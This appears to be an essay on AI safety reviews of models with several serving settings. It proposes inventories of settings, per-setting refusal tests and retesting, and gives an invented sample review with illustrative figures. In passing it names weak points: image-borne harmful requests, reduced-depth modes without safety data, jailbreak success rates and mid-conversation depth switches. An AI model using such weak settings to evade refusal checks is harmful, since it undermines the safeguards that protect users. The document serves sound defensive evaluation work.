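Counting tested settings is harder to game if the list comes from the software that runs the service and each setting has to pass a behavioural test. But a developer could still treat all requests with images as one setting and test only those with harmful typed words, which models refuse much more reliably than harmful pictures. The reviewer therefore needs to approve the categories before seeing the results.

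Developers have good commercial reasons to keep architecture secret, and a public inventory could also help attackers find weak settings. The EU's rules already offer a compromise by letting providers give the AI Office details that the public doesn't see, with legal protection for trade secrets. An outside tester may need even less detail, because a provider could offer access to "depth A" and "depth B" without explaining how they differ. The tester would still have to trust that the provider had listed every setting, so someone with access to the serving software should check the list.

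The most serious objection to including coverage in an architecture review is that testing behaviour directly may be enough. If a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones in every setting, it hardly matters which neurons the safety data activated. OpenAI and Anthropic report how their models respond in different circumstances, but they don't publish neuron or expert coverage with those results.

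This is a good argument against requiring an internal coverage score, but it doesn't remove the need for an inventory of settings. A tester who uses only the public interface might never encounter the reduced depth that a service switches to during heavy traffic. Behavioural tests are sufficient only if the tester knows which settings exist and can select them.

A full assessment of dangerous capabilities in 96 settings would be wasteful and hard to justify under the code's principle of proportionality. The developer can instead screen each setting with 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, for a total of 5,760 automated tests, and reserve expert testing for the main setting and any others that perform noticeably worse in screening.

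### Three ways to write the rule

| Rule | What the developer must do | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Reach a set score, such as 95% of experts | Safety data that miss a large part of the model | The score may have little to do with refusal |
| Disclosed inventory with tests | List every available setting and report results for each | Weak settings at release | It fails if the list is incomplete |
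| Retesting after changes | Repeat the tests before a new setting goes into use | Weak settings added later | It misses gaps that were present from the start |

Suppose a provider launches a looped model at four loops and later switches to two. Its safety data haven't changed, so a coverage score from the original review would stay the same. The inventory would reveal a safety problem at two loops only if the provider had listed and tested that depth at launch. With a rule requiring retesting before a change in depth, the provider would find the problem before the switch. If the provider had offered both depths from the start, no switch would trigger a retest, so the problem would show up only through the inventory.

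The best rule therefore combines an inventory with retesting. Coverage scores can help the developer choose tests, but they shouldn't determine whether a model passes. The rule also needs numerical limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal. One set of limits is unlikely to suit both a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers, so developers could set and justify their own before testing, as signatories to the EU code already do for systemic risks.

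For a closed service, the inventory should include every setting the provider's software can select, including fallbacks. For open weights, it should include every depth the released software supports, since the developer can't control which one people use. Combinations of experts are too numerous to list, so the developer should test requests that rely on poorly covered experts instead.

Providers should retest a model after any change to its depth, the number of experts per token, the encoder, the types of input or output, the precision of the weights, or the safeguards around the model. They can start with a short screen and run full tests if the results differ. The European Commission could move the EU code in this direction by replacing "increase in inference compute" with "change in inference compute", and by listing depth among the settings for which providers compare scores.

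### A sample review record

The record below is for an invented mixture-of-experts model that accepts images and runs at two depths. All the figures are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | 40 layers; the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token in each layer |
| Input and output | Text and images in; text out |
| Depths | Full (40 layers) and economy (28 layers); the service picks one for each request |
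| Access | Through the provider's service only; users can't choose the depth |
| Limits set before testing | 95% confidence that harmful compliance is below 3% in each row, which allows 3 failures in 300; no more than 8% of harmless requests refused |
| Test conditions | Final weights and the service's own system prompt; guard model off |

The provider ran 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests for each row:

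| Depth and input | Safety examples in training | Harmful requests answered | 95% upper bound | Harmless requests refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, text | 20,000 | 1 | 1.6% | 12 (4%) | Pass |
| Economy, text | 0 | 3 | 2.6% | 15 (5%) | Pass |
| Full, image, harm in typed words | 3,000 | 2 | 2.1% | 18 (6%) | Pass |
| Economy, image, harm in typed words | 0 | 21 | 9.9% | 12 (4%) | Fail |
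| Full, image, harm only in picture | 1,000 | 3 | 2.6% | 21 (7%) | Pass |
| Economy, image, harm only in picture | 0 | 36 | 15.5% | 9 (3%) | Fail |

The rest of the page records the other checks and the decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expert coverage | At full depth, 91% of experts processed at least 1,000 safety tokens; the model answered 2 of 300 harmful requests that relied heavily on the others |
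| Jailbreaks | Attacks built at each depth and tried at both; the highest success rate in a setting approved for release was 4%, against a limit of 5% |
| Untested | Conversations that change depth; requests with more than one image; quantized weights |
| Decision | Release text at both depths and images at full depth only; accept one image per conversation; don't serve quantized weights |
| Condition of release | When a user adds an image, process the whole conversation again at full depth and keep it there |
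| Next review | Before any change to the depths, experts, image encoder, weights, system prompt or guard |

The safety data cover two of the model's four settings, or 50%. A rule requiring more than 50% coverage would have blocked economy mode for text, which passed, while a rule accepting 50% would have allowed economy mode for images, which failed badly. The results for each row allow a better decision than either rule.

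The release condition addresses a gap the provider could easily overlook. If a conversation begins with text in economy mode, the model may have stored internal states computed with fewer layers. When the user adds an image, later tokens can attend to those states even if the model now runs every layer. Reprocessing the conversation avoids this untested mixture but requires some extra computation.

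Suppose the provider later quantizes the weights to save memory and repeats the 300 harmful text requests in economy mode. The new version answers 12 requests that the old one refused and refuses 2 that the old one answered, so the number answered rises from 3 to 13, well over the limit. If quantization had no effect on refusal, each of the 14 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The provider should keep using the old weights in economy mode until it has repaired and retested the new ones.
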